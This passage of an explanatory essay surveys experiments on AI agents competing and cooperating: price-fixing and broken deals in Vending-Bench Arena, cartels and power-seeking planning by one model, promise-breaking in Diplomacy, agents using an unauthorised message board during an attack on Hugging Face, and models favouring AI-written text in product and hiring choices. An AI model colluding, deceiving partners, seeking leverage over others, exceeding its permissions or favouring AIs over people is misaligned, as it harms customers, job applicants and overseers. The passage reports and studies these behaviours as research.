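Vending-Bench Arena, a test designed by the company Andon Labs, comes closer to a contest between real rivals. Models from different developers run competing vending machines for a simulated year. They can email one another, trade goods and send money.

TechFeed reported on a round in July 2026 in which GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The agents knew their competitors were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the agents began to coordinate prices after learning that their machines would compete on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

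Similar behaviour had appeared in earlier rounds. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price collusion when it faced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to turn one competitor into a customer dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate that competitor's prices.

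The behaviour recurred in several models, but not consistently. Andon Labs says that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped the deceptive and power-seeking tactics, and that Fable 5 brought them back. Andon Labs judges the agents only by how much money they have at the end, which rewards any collusion that works. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the deal even though it knew the others were AIs, but a single round is not enough to tell whether it won because of that.

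### Keeping promises

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players represent European powers before the First World War. They negotiate, then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Players may promise each other anything, but their promises are not binding.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested language models on the board game Diplomacy, following the model that played France in eight games per model. One AI judge sorted its promises by type, and another checked them against its next orders. The models most often broke promises to support another player or join an attack. Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored promises of neutrality, which made up 49% and 42% of their promises, respectively. Staying out of a region may be easier than helping another player because it doesn't require committing any forces. At Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal mostly promised to stay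 out of each other's regions.

Diplomacy also resembles the colonial contest in that countries such as Belgium and Serbia start the game with no player to represent them, and the seven powers compete to take them. But players win by conquest and the rules allow them to lie. A model that seizes Serbia and breaks a promise is playing the game as designed, so its behavior is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

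Messages can still help when nobody has to honour them. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers let agents exchange one short sentence before each move in a repeated game. They told the agents the messages were not commitments, and in one version asked each to represent a nation. They concluded that the messages made play more stable, but two agents can also settle into a stable conflict.

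Neither experiment gave the agents a way to make a binding agreement. The fines in *Institutional AI* come closest, but the researchers designed and imposed them. To test whether AIs could build an enforcer like Consensus-1 themselves, researchers would have to let two agents design one and give each a reason to sabotage it.

Agents have also coordinated outside such games. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board while some of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) recounts this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of his joint inquiry with the evaluation group METR. However, these agents all came from one developer and were not rivals.

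### Do AIs prefer other AIs?

A rule that protected only what AIs owned would require AIs to treat one another differently from people. Laurito (2024) looked for an early sign of this in *AI-AI Bias*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several other models chose between pairs of products, academic papers or films, with one description written by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the option that a model had described, although nobody had asked them to favour AI writing. Laurito concluded that AI assistants might favour other AIs, and people who use AI, over people who do not.

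The models may have preferred the model-written descriptions simply because they were better. Preferring a clear advertisement is also very different from refusing to recognise someone's property. Christian kings knew which rulers were Christian, but a model that picks the smoother description may not be responding to who wrote it.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied a similar bias in models that screen job applicants. The models preferred résumés they had written themselves over those written by people or other models. This bias ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models tested. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who had written their own.

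A model's bias towards its own writing is a poor basis for an alliance of AIs against people. It would exclude rival models as well as people, and a person could avoid exclusion by using that model to write. The bias is also easy to weaken. Xu and colleagues reduced it substantially with two simple methods that interfered with a model's ability to recognise its own text.

Assadi and his critics disagree about whether an AI that robbed people would lose the trust of other AIs. Researchers could test a small version of this with present models by letting several agents trade with one another and with people, having one agent take a person's assets, and seeing whether the others stopped dealing with it. They could then repeat the test with an AI as the victim. If the agents punished only the theft from the AI, they would be applying a membership test much like Alexander's.
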